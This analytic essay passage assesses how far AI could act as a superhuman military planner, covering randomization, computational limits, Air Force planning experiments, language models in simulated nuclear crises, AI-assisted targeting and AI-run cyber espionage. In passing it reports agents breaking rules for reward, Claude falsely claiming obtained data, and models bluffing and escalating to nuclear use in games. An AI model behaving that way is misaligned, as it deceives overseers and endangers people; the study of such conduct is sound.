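A better strategist has no advantage in guessing a choice made at random. In a simple guessing game, an attacker can take the left road or the right one, and the defender, who has enough reserves for only one road, has to guess which. If the attacker tosses a fair coin each time, any defender, however skilled, guesses right half the time. In Fearon's version, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, a general tosses the coin in private. An AI could in principle calculate how the coin will land, but it has no way to get the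 exact measurements of the toss that it would need. It can learn of the choice only after the general gives the order.

The situation changes if the attacker has a habit, such as taking the left road 60 percent of the time. A defender who notices this should guess left every time, and will then be right in 60 percent of rounds. (Guessing left only 60 percent of the time would lower this to 52 percent.) If whoever wins the most rounds wins the match, the defender wins about 75 percent of 11-round matches. With the same edge in each round, the defender wins about 98 percent of 101-round matches, because luck matters less over more rounds.

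A good reply to Weisiger is that a superhuman planner may not need a single brilliant move if it can make thousands of slightly better decisions about convoys, artillery, repairs and patrols. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay about limits on computing, similarly argues that small advantages in intelligence can bring disproportionately large returns.

The outcome of a war does not always depend on the total number of rounds won. If the defender had to be right in all 11 rounds, one who guessed right 60 percent of the time would succeed about once in 280 attempts. A surprise attack that has to work the first time is closer to this case. A long war of attrition is closer to the match of 101 rounds, because neither side loses everything through one mistake. So the same skill might be worth a lot in one war and very little in another.

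Some decisions also come only once. Weisiger's example is the German attack on France in 1940. The Germans drew French and British forces into the Low Countries and then attacked through the Ardennes. If the Allies had realized this sooner, they could have cut off and surrounded the attackers. An AGI might have found the best gamble available, but it could still have failed. Historians know that the German plan worked, which makes it look more certain than it was.

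Randomizing also has a drawback. The National Interest's *Explained* points out that somebody who plays rock-paper-scissors at random only breaks even on average, even against an opponent who always plays rock and could be beaten every time. The drawback can be greater in war, since one road is usually better than the other. An attacker who tosses a coin will sometimes send tanks down a road with weak bridges. The coin toss is also much less useful if the defender mines the better road or keeps reserves at a junction that gives access to both.

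A clever strategist can change the conditions of a conflict instead of predicting the enemy better. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues more generally that AI is unlikely to break hard limits, for instance by predicting chaotic systems, and more likely to find unexpected ways around the assumptions behind them. For example, a general can make his choice unpredictable by flipping a fair coin, but a spy standing next to him can see how it lands. The enemy can also change the conditions, and the weaker side has more reason to.

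*Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* tries to derive a formal limit on AI from unpredictability. It presents a theorem that four conditions cannot all hold: a human is strategically unpredictable, a machine is superhuman, the players are rational, and the machine's strategy is accessible. The theorem is weak evidence about war because an army would rarely have access to the strategy of its enemy's AI.

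### How predictable armies are

The value of a superhuman planner depends a good deal on whether real armed forces split their choices closer to 50/50 or to 60/40, and nobody seems to have measured this. There are reasons to expect some predictability. Ships need ports and tanks need fuel, roads and bridges, so many options that appear on a map are impractical. Armies also drill routines so that thousands of people can act together without discussing it first, and an army that made every choice at random would have trouble supplying its own units.

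Nuclear forces have these habits too. Lin (2025), in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, reports that analysts worry AI could help an enemy find mobile missile launchers by combining better surveillance with a better understanding of the routines and doctrine that influence where they go. A launcher crew has a limited number of suitable roads and hiding places, and it probably practices at some of them more than others.

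In December 1972, American B-52 bombers attacked North Vietnam for three nights along much the same routes and at similar altitudes. On the third night, North Vietnamese missiles shot down six of them. The US Air Force then varied its routes and timing. A large, modern air force had been easy to predict even though its crews' lives depended on being unpredictable, but it changed within days once the losses made the problem clear. A planner who exploited such a habit less aggressively might benefit for longer, because the enemy would take longer to notice.

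A military staff could also use AI to remove its own habits. It can use software to look for patterns in its orders, and it can choose at random by flipping a coin. An advantage that comes from the enemy's predictability is therefore likely to be greatest early in a war, or against an enemy that doesn't know it is fighting a superhuman planner.

Deception can also keep a contest from coming down to chance, because it can make a sensible opponent predictable. In 1940, the French and British commanders sent their forces north in response to the attack they could see, as the Germans had expected. An AI that could model what enemy officers believe might create such situations more often than people can.

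But both sides can use deception. The "fog-of-war machines" that RAND's researchers would use to hide forces come from Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), and Karadeniz's (2025) review of the book calls them one of its most inventive ideas. Weisiger adds that a military AGI might have blind spots, especially when it is new, and that enemies would look for them. Today's AI can solve very hard problems yet fail at basic ones. An enemy who found such a weakness could use it against every copy of the system.

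### What a superintelligence could not work out

Fearon suggests starting with what a superintelligence could not do, partly because nobody can plan against an AI with unlimited powers. He lists the laws of physics, randomization, complicated events about which essential information is missing, and tasks that require many people to coordinate. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) has a longer list of physical limits, including the speed of light, the least energy a computation can use and the most information a given space can hold. These physical limits are real but too loose to constrain a commander much in practice.

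Missing information is a more practical limit. Fearon doubts that AGI could tell whether the United States and China will go to war in a particular year, because the answer depends on too many small interactions that nobody can observe. It might give a good probability instead, but there would be no way to check it. Weather forecasters can test their 70 percent forecasts against thousands of days, but a forecast about a war that has never happened comes from models and simulations. Even if the AI's forecast were better than a human's, its owners might have no way to know.

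Some of this uncertainty can't be removed. *The Power of Intelligence* explains that in a chaotic system, tiny uncertainties at the scale of atoms can grow until they affect large objects, and no intelligence can eliminate them by measurement. An essay in The Intrinsic Perspective asks how a superintelligence could conquer the world if it can't predict next week's weather. One reader replies in a comment that you don't need to predict the weather if your plan works in any weather. A good staff already tries to plan this way, for example by keeping a reserve because it doesn't know where it will need one. A better planner might find more plans that work under many conditions, though such plans usually do worse than the best plan for the conditions that actually occur.

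Other information may be available but take too long to process. *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Geist and Alvin Moon, sketches a framework for identifying such limits. Fearon cites it for constraints that come from physics and from the difficulty of the computation itself. If radar finds 40 objects, each of which could be a missile launcher or a decoy, there are about a trillion possible combinations, and each additional object doubles that number. More sensors can rule out some combinations, but they also add data that the computer has to reconcile with the rest.

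Geist's book applies this to the search for nuclear weapons. In Lin's summary, it gives two reasons why more data won't lift the fog of war. First, the data may be wrong, because enemies plant false information, sensors fail and "meteorologists might be drunk". Deciding which reports to ignore requires a theory of which ones are reliable, and that theory can't come from the same doubtful reports. Second, the computing needed to combine the data can grow faster than any supply of computers.

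The second argument has the same weakness as the RAND researchers' point about NP-hard problems. As *10 quick takes about AGI* notes, results of this kind mainly concern methods that solve every case. Lin adds that some approximate methods come with a guarantee. For example, if the best possible search plan would find 40 launchers, a plan guaranteed to be within a factor of two would find at least 20. Finding half of the enemy's launchers would be a major success in a conventional war but a catastrophe in a surprise attack meant to prevent nuclear retaliation. The limits Geist describes therefore protect nuclear forces much better than an ordinary army.

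Easy cases may also be rarer in war than in business. An army can scatter decoys to make its enemy's planning harder, while a delivery company's customers don't try to disrupt its route planning. Lin points out that a country hiding its missiles knows its own systems better than the attacker does and can test its countermeasures against simulated attacks, while the attacker has to guess what those countermeasures are. When radar made bombers visible, air forces dropped strips of metal, jammed the radar and flew low.

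Fearon's last limit is that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm requires thousands of decisions about factories, budgets and training, and the people making them want different things and keep information to themselves. He compares this difficulty to a law of physics and cites Arrow's theorem, which proves that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. The comparison seems too strong, because the theorem rules out a perfect method but allows many adequate ones, and armies don't usually decide by vote. The problem of private information is harder to dismiss, because a unit that exaggerates how much fuel it needs will mislead an AI staff as easily as a human one. Robots that report their fuel levels accurately would reduce this problem.

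Against a nuclear power, all these limits apply at once. Fearon argues that AGI could free its owner from the fear of nuclear retaliation only through a strike that destroyed all of the enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defense against them. The attacker would get only one attempt at the strike, which would involve thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse together. If an attacker had an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, at least one would survive about 40 percent of the time. The defender could lower the attacker's chances by using decoys, isolating its command networks, or moving submarines into a large lake. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop a bomb smuggled into a city. The nuclear power could therefore still retaliate, which is why Fearon thinks small, poor North Korea is fairly safe from invasion. Some researchers who take superintelligence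 seriously agree, and IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* predicts that even a superintelligence would struggle against nuclear deterrence. The danger may instead come from states' fear of losing their ability to retaliate. Horowitz (2026) thinks that states with less confidence in this ability are more likely to use AI in ways that let a crisis escalate at machine speed.

### Speed and hacking

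A planner can also win by being faster. Suppose that two armies each need 24 hours to plan an operation and 12 to move their troops, and that AI cuts one side's planning time to an hour. That side can now act every 13 hours instead of every 36, almost three times for each enemy move. It might catch the two halves of the enemy's army before they join up, which could be worth as much as doubling the effectiveness of its weapons. But even if the AI planned instantly, the troops would still take 12 hours to move. To gain much more, the army would need faster vehicles, or weapons already within range.

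Weisiger accepts that AGI could fight faster than people can, for instance with drone swarms that overwhelm a local defense, but he doubts this advantage would last against a capable enemy. In Ukraine, both sides have answered drones with jamming and simple nets, and any weapon that gives one side an advantage becomes the other's first target. The army with AGI would have to keep replacing what it lost, so its production rate would limit how long it could use its speed. Weisiger also thinks armies will get many of the benefits of speed from AI well short of AGI, which would leave less for AGI to add.

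Speed may help defenders more than attackers. Fearon guesses that better targeting would favor the defense, because an attacker has to cross open ground to take territory. He still expects whoever uses AGI first to make some gains, as Azerbaijan did with its early use of drones in Nagorno-Karabakh. He expects gains against a nuclear power to be limited to territory that the defender doesn't consider vital.

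A superhuman planner seems most useful for hacking, because one discovery may work against thousands of machines and an attacker can often try again. Weisiger calls hacking the most plausible area for AGI to do much better than people. Fearon agrees that one side's conventional forces could become much more powerful for a while if only that side could find and remove every intrusion into its own networks while disabling the enemy's communications.

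Weisiger points out that Russia is a capable attacker and has had every reason to use all its cyber weapons against Ukraine, but it hasn't disabled Ukrainian society. A superhuman hacker might do better than human ones, but it would still face defenses, and many of these, such as physically separating a network from the internet, don't depend on outsmarting the attacker. Fearon notes that to disarm a nuclear state through a cyberattack, the attacker would have to follow up with bombs or overthrow the government before the networks came back.

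If both sides have such AI, hacking might even make war less attractive. Neither could be sure its own systems would work, and when something failed, its officers wouldn't know whether the enemy or a bug had caused it. Fearon thinks this could slightly discourage war, since a complicated attack is a bad idea for an army that doesn't trust its own computers.

A superhuman planner that won the fighting would still have to turn victory into the political outcome its government wanted. Weisiger observes that military weakness was not the reason the United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq. He doubts that AI could persuade people to act against their core interests, and suggests that a population that suspected AGI propaganda might resist an occupier harder. Writers who expect AI to take power through persuasion would dispute his doubts about persuasion,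 but their scenarios mostly involve an AI that officials already trust, and an occupied population would have little reason to trust an occupier's AI.

### Prediction and judgment

Some critics think a better planner would still leave the most important part of strategy to people. In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue that AI makes prediction easier and so makes the things prediction depends on more valuable, especially good data and clear judgment. Georgia Tech, where Lindsay works, describes the account as dividing a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Suppose a drone films a column of trucks. From this data, software predicts an 80 percent chance that the trucks carry ammunition and a 20 percent chance that they carry refugees. Somebody then has to judge whether a 20 percent chance of killing refugees is acceptable, and a missile crew acts on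 the answer. Better software might raise the 80 percent to 95, but somebody would still have to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

In Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war*, Avi Goldfarb and Lindsay write that machines may still be able to replace people when a problem is well defined and relevant data is plentiful. They argue that these conditions are rare in war, so they expect armed forces to need more people to decide which data to collect and which predictions to make.

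Their argument fits the software that was common when they made it, which mostly classified images and estimated probabilities. But suppose a general orders an AI agent to hold a river line for three days. The agent has to decide which crossings to defend, which to give up, how much ammunition to save for the third day and when to sacrifice one unit to save another. The general never mentioned these subgoals, and choosing between them takes judgment in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense, because the agent has to weigh one aim against another.

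Agents already make choices of this kind in civilian work, including AI research at OpenAI, where people still set the priorities. People keep the larger aims, but AI now makes many of the smaller judgments that people used to make in pursuing them. These judgments can be bad, as in the cases where agents knowingly broke rules to get a reward. Those cases support Goldfarb and Lindsay's view that people need to be clearer about what they want, but they also show that an AI will make the judgment anyway if nobody else does.

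Lindsay (2025) maintains his position in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*. He puts the chance of AGI in the near future at approximately zero and says that judgment remains as much a human function as it was in the Bronze Age. He quotes the philosopher John Haugeland that computers "don't give a damn", and argues that people who will kill and die for a cause have commitments that a machine lacks. That is a stronger reason not to let a machine decide what a war is for than to think it would plan badly, since a chess program can sacrifice its queen at the right moment without caring about the result.

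War, unlike chess, has no fixed definition of winning. A president who tells an AI to win has not said how many deaths are acceptable or which allies matter most. The AI could try to predict the president's answers from earlier decisions, which might work quite well where there are many of them. For example, it could learn how much fuel a commander likes to keep in reserve from thousands of old orders. But it would have almost no earlier decisions to help it predict whether a president would give up an ally's capital to avoid a nuclear war, and the president may not know either.

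## What AI does in military planning and operations today

Armed forces in 2026 use AI mostly as a tool, and sometimes as an adviser that proposes targets or short plans for officers to accept or reject. AI has come closest to running a campaign in cyber espionage, where it has done most of the work between a few human decisions. No government is known to have asked an AI what the aims of a war should be. Official plans for military AI go well beyond current practice.

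### The Pentagon's plans

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the US armed forces to become an "AI-first" force. His strategy memo for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, set up seven projects. The one closest to the strategic-actor model is Agent Network, which is supposed to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it and checking the result. Agent Network could therefore cover everything from the operational level of war down to a single attack, but Hegseth did not specify which decisions, if any, the agents would make on their own.

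Most of the strategy is about adoption. Hegseth wants troops to have the latest models within 30 days of their public release. An office that refuses to share data with the Pentagon's AI office must justify the refusal to a senior official within seven days. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive internal rules, but not requirements set by law. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding. Hegseth also told the armed forces to redesign their methods as if today's AI had existed from the start, much as factory owners eventually rebuilt their plants around electric motors.

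Hegseth is trying to shorten the adoption lag by ordering less time for testing, doctrine and some approvals, without waiting for AI to speed up that work. If he succeeds, the lag will shrink even if AI could shorten only a small share of it. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". By "alignment" he may have meant agreement between offices rather than AI that follows its operators' goals. If he meant AI, this is the attitude that Hendrycks and his co-authors expect military competition to produce.

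An order is evidence of what a government wants, but armed forces have often wanted capabilities for decades without getting them. The seven projects were supposed to give users their first demonstrations by July 2026. Even after a successful demonstration of Agent Network, a headquarters would still be far from relying on agents to plan a campaign.

People, not an AI, will run the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which is meant to bring the services' drones and robots together under one organization. Hegseth announced it in September 2026 as a four-star command, the highest level in the US military. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that one of the command's purposes is to fix a buying system that can't keep up with technology. Each service will also set up its own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational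 change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

This is the kind of reorganization that Horowitz considers more important than the technology itself, so the command is better evidence for the enabling-technology model than for the strategic-actor model. The planned pace fits the enabling-technology model less well. According to an internal memo covered in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the command is meant to begin operating by October 1, 2027, a year after the announcement, whereas the Army needed twelve years to replace its fitness test. But even if the new headquarters opens on time, it may still take years to change how forces fight.

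### Battle plans in seconds

The best public evidence on AI as a planning adviser comes from a series of US Air Force experiments called DASH, in which software teams build planning tools and the Air Force compares the tools with its own staff. Both produce "courses of action", short plans for a particular problem, such as how to strike a set of targets with the aircraft available.

In the second experiment, in 2025, the teams had two weeks to build their tools. Human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, and the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, or about 400 times as many per minute, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Some of the AI's plans would not have worked. The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, and an officer needs more expertise to catch these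 than to catch absurd ones.

In the official results, the software was about as accurate as the human staff. In one case, according to MilitarySpot's *Air Force using AI in complex battlespaces*, a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. Suppose that seven of every ten plans are valid and that an officer takes two minutes to check each one. The staff would then have seven good plans after 20 minutes, compared with at most three in 16 minutes when people write their own. This is about twice the rate, not 400 times. Two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour, and an officer checking at two minutes each would need more than 200 hours to review the output of either one.

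The two minutes are an assumption, and an army could use a second AI to check the plans. If the army doesn't trust AI enough for that, the time people need to check plans will determine how much it gains from faster planning.

The third experiment, in September 2025, was more favorable to AI because it also showed a difference in quality. Seven teams brought tools to Las Vegas, where American, Canadian and British personnel worked on problems such as an airstrike, the loss of an air base and the defense of a drifting warship. People took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and evaluators considered 48 percent of these viable. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable, according to the Air Force account by Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

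The 97 percent figure is the best tool's score, while the 48 percent figure is for people in general. The organizers had also deliberately given the staff unfamiliar problems under time pressure. Most of the staff knew air operations but not electronic warfare or the other services' equipment, and one had only two years of training. Everyone received about 20 pages of instructions and data beforehand. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that people often forgot or misremembered this material and the best AI tools did not. The company with the winning tool had worked through the whole package in advance, cleaning up the spreadsheets and converting the written parts into a form its software could use.

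In a real war, somebody would have to repeat that preparation every time the situation changed, and much of the data would be missing or false. The experiment used unclassified approximations of real weapons data, partly because approving new software for the classified networks might take months. Organizers also added weather effects by hand. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

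Writing courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing a plan people can carry out. If every step took 19 minutes, the whole process would take a little over four hours, and an AI that did one step in a minute would shorten it by about 7 percent. The Air Force expects other tools to take over the remaining steps. If each of those also took a minute, the process would take about 13 minutes, plus the time people spent on approval.

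A forecaster who uses the strategic-actor model can fairly point out that small teams built software that beat trained professionals at part of their job, and that AI has improved a great deal since September 2025. But the evaluators judged whether a plan was viable, not whether it would beat an enemy trying to disrupt it. A plan can use the right missile and sensor and still attack the wrong place. The problems were also tactical, and people had an hour to solve them, so the results are weak evidence about planning campaigns.

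### Nuclear crises between language models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, the strategy scholar Kenneth Payne (2026) gave AI a much larger role than any government has proposed. He had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play national leaders in simulated crises between two nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, totaling 21 games and 329 turns.

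Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time, so neither could react to the other's move until the next turn. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Sometimes the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident or an unauthorized attack, and the other side could not tell that this had happened.

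The models learned and exploited each other's habits. When the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time. At higher stakes, it went further than it had announced in 60 to 70 percent of its moves. However, its opponents did not adjust to this pattern, even though it was in their record of the game. Gemini relied most on unpredictability and won the fewest games.

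The results depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. The table leaves out the three games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 was so restrained in games without a deadline that its opponents safely took territory from it, but it escalated sharply when it was about to run out of time. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12 and interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won.

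Payne argues that training had taught GPT-5.2 to avoid escalation up to a threshold, and that the prospect of certain defeat pushed it past that threshold. But GPT-5.2 played only 12 games and won six. If deadlines made no difference, chance alone would split the wins this unevenly between games with and without deadlines about 6 percent of the time. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which might explain the difference. The result is still a useful warning about delegating decisions to an AI, because an army that had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without deadlines would have expected it to be cautious.

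At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases accidents turned an already extreme move by GPT-5.2 into the most extreme one. Opponents de-escalated only 25 percent of the time in response to nuclear threats and attacks. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering.

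These figures describe how the models played a simulated contest, not the odds that an AI adviser would recommend nuclear war. Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial", and they reward winning. The models were told to play leaders, and nobody would die if they escalated. People often take risks in a board game that they would not take in office. A simulation can't show whether a model would behave the same way if it believed the crisis was real, or whether a president would listen to it. Payne did not run the same games with human players, so the experiment can't show that the models were more aggressive than people would have been under these rules. He does cite an earlier study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

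The experiment supports one part of the strategic-actor model by showing that three general-purpose language models could bluff, keep track of an opponent's reputation and reason about what the opponent believed, without specific training for a nuclear crisis. The models only played one another, so the results don't show whether they do this better than the best people. The experiment also tested bargaining rather than the conduct of a military campaign, since a model that chose a major offensive got one immediately, without having to secure fuel or persuade commanders. Payne assigned the models their roles and their conflict, so the games are no evidence that an AI would develop strategic aims of its own.

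### Targeting in the Iran war

In 2026, the US military used frontier models in real operations, including the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela. *AI Technology Played a Key Role in U.S. Capture of Nicolás Maduro* (Martinez, 2026) reported that a court ruling had confirmed the use of Claude, but Claude's function in the operation remains undisclosed. Much more is known about the use of AI in the war against Iran, which began on February 28.

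The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in a sworn statement in June that the Maven targeting system had enabled US forces to use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in four days. He also praised the contribution of Grok, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. C4ISRNet's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026) reports that Maven's users process nearly two billion tokens, or about 1.5 billion words, a day on the top-secret network. By Narayanan and Kapoor's standard of actual use, the US military has adopted language models in earnest, at least for work related to targeting and intelligence.

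Stanley made the statement to support the government's side in a lawsuit over a power plant that supplies xAI, so he had a reason to emphasize Grok. He did not explain how operators used Grok. Maven originally ran on Claude. According to The Express Tribune's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (2026), the government acknowledged in March that it was still using Claude in the war. It is therefore unclear how much either model contributed to the 2,000 strikes.

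The government had ended its contracts with Anthropic just before the war because the company refused to let it use Claude for fully automated strikes or mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth's strategy had already called for models without such restrictions. The dispute shows that a supplier can try to limit an AI's role, and that a government may respond by finding another supplier. It also shows some of the friction that the enabling-technology model predicts, since the military used Claude in the war just after deciding to stop using it.

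Commanders insist that people made the decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the war effort, said in March that AI could cut hours or days of work to seconds, but that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* points out that Stanley's filing did not describe Grok as making battlefield decisions independently. Cooper has also spoken of the speed of "AI war planning", in a briefing quoted in GovCIO Media's *Iran Strikes Showcase American AI, Drone and Cyber Advances*, but he was describing finding and attacking targets. On this evidence, AI served as a tool and an adviser at the tactical level.

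It is harder to establish how closely people reviewed the targets. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One team reviewing them all that day would have had about 86 seconds for each, while 20 teams working around the clock would have had almost half an hour. The military has not published the number of reviewers, and it had probably prepared many of the targets long before the war. Steven Feldstein, a former US official interviewed in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), thinks operators had far too little time to make sure they were attacking legitimate targets.

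On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. The Pentagon has not released its findings. O'Connor cites media reports in which US officials confirmed American involvement, and which attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outdated intelligence and ignored warnings have also caused such disasters without AI. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that mistakes often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed them up if it copies how the military already works. He considers checking the results afterwards more important than whether a person or a machine made the decision.

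The war also tests the value of faster targeting. In July, Cooper reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted their list of targets. Yet in late November, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively blockaded. Feldstein attributes this to American leaders confusing speed and scale with victory. Steckler had reached a similar judgment about the first weeks of the war.

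This is strong evidence that AI can greatly improve one step of a war without improving the outcome much. It is weaker evidence against the strategic-actor model, because nobody put an AI in charge of deciding what the bombing should achieve or asked it whether bombing was the right way to achieve it. A forecaster who expects superhuman planners could reply that the campaign had plenty of targets but lacked a good strategy, which such a planner would supply. Even then, the president might not have accepted its advice.

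The war seems to have sped up adoption, as Steckler expected a major war to do. *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reports that technical experts built the prototypes with staff at US Transportation Command during the fighting. The head of Air Force special operations said that an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" and that necessity had pushed his service to use what was available (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*). Both accounts of success come from the armed forces themselves, and the Transportation Command apps were prototypes, not yet systems that thousands of people depend on. But in both cases people adapted existing AI to a military job during a war rather than over a decade.

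The enemy had access to similar technology. Anthropic disclosed that an Iran-linked adversary had used Claude to try to target US naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*. This fits Horowitz's scenario, in which military AI stays close to commercial products and spreads quickly. The United States still had an advantage because it also had the satellites, the aircraft and the missiles.

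### Cyber espionage

AI does a larger share of the work in cyber operations than in any other field close to war. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted an espionage operation by a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion, such as approving the move from gathering information to attacking.

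This fits the Marine Corps definition of a campaign fairly well, since it was a set of related operations that served one objective. Claude acted as a delegated commander under a very small human staff. If people did 10 to 20 percent of the work at their usual speed and the AI's share took no time, such an operation would go five to ten times faster than one run entirely by people. This estimate is rough because people's share of the tasks may differ from their share of the time. The same calculation for OpenAI's coding agents gave a speedup of about 1.9 times.

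The difference makes sense in terms of the compressible share, since espionage of this kind skips most of the slow steps and the group could use a commercial model almost as soon as it came out. Even here, people had to check Claude's work, because it sometimes claimed to have obtained information it had not, or presented public information as secret.

AI has become considerably better at hacking since 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability, and offered it to selected organizations to help them secure their software. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June. It found a jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. The difference matters for forecasts because an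 attacker has to find a flaw before exploiting it.

The espionage case is the strongest evidence so far that AI can conduct operations rather than merely speed up a person's work. But stealing data from a few organizations is much easier than disabling a country's armed forces at a chosen moment, because espionage can succeed even if most of the attempted break-ins fail. The operation also served human aims throughout. AI agents have sometimes taken actions that nobody intended, in tests and in ordinary use, but no known incident comes close to a military campaign in pursuit of an AI's own aims.

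### New situations and simple mistakes

Critics of military AI have long doubted that it could cope with situations nobody has trained for, which arise constantly in war. ARC-AGI-3, a test run by the ARC Prize Foundation, measures a simple form of this ability. The player enters a small interactive environment without instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored less than 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent.

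It did so in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. In the standard setup it scored 70.3 percent, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent. Similarly, in the Air Force's third experiment, the best planning tool came from the company that had prepared the data most thoroughly. In both cases, part of the performance came from people's work to fit the AI to the task, as expected under the enabling-technology model.

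Still, even without that help, AI went from almost complete failure to at least 70 percent in eight months. Forecasters who expected AI to remain unable to handle unfamiliar problems for decades should revise their forecasts. But the test differs greatly from war, because its environments have fixed rules and no enemy who studies the player and changes the rules when the player starts to win.

Reliability is a separate problem. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86 percent when a question counted as correct only if the model answered it correctly every time, across repeated tries and slightly different versions.

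A 3 percent error rate compounds when an AI has to make many judgments in a row. If a plan depends on 20 independent judgments, each with a 97 percent chance of being right, all 20 will be right only 54 percent of the time. This probably overstates the danger in ordinary work, because Kelly and colleagues built the questions from ones that some model had already gotten wrong, and because an agent can often notice and correct a mistake, though it may not get the chance in combat. Human staffs make mistakes too, as the 48 percent in the Air Force experiment shows, but officers tend to make different mistakes from one another, while thousands of copies of one model may make the same mistake at the same time.

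In the exam, 73 percent of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, and giving a model more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. This weakness matters more for an AI that looks for missile launchers in drone video, where mistakes can kill people within minutes, than for one that compares supply plans, which works mostly with words and numbers.

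## Who holds which view, and whether the framing explains it

Forecasters might disagree about the pace of military change simply because they expect advanced AI at different times. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 would then expect armies to change sooner than someone who expects it in 2050, whichever of the two models each used. If dates explained the whole disagreement, people who agreed on the date of AGI would also largely agree on how fast armies would change afterwards. The best available evidence comes from a survey of national security professionals, a set of interviews, and some well-known forecasters' writing on both questions.

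### A survey of 111 practitioners

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 American practitioners by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Of these, 87 percent had worked in the US government, typically for about ten years, and the group included retired generals and former assistant secretaries. They answered more than 70 questions between April 30 and July 15, 2026.

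The survey defined AGI as AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. The median respondent expected it in 2032, and 80 percent expected it by 2035. The median date for superintelligence was 2038, although 20 people said it would never follow. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues consider these dates close to those of professional forecasters, including the AI Futures Project.

The practitioners also wrote about what would help or hinder the US military in integrating AI. They most often mentioned the need for a workforce that understands what AI can and can't do. Many thought the main technical constraint was data that different systems could not share, and one ranked it above talent, computing power and doctrine. Slow procurement came up in about a quarter of the answers on constraints, and a culture that punishes failure came up in others. Much like Horowitz, one respondent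 expected the military with "the highest learning rate" to do best, even if its AI was slightly worse.

A group whose median member expects AGI in about six years still said the main constraints were institutional. This counts against the idea that timelines explain the whole disagreement, but less strongly than it first seems, because a question about integration invites answers about institutions. Nobody asked the respondents how many years armies would need to change once AGI existed, and the published results don't compare the constraints named by people who expect AGI in 2028 with those named by people who expect it in 2045.

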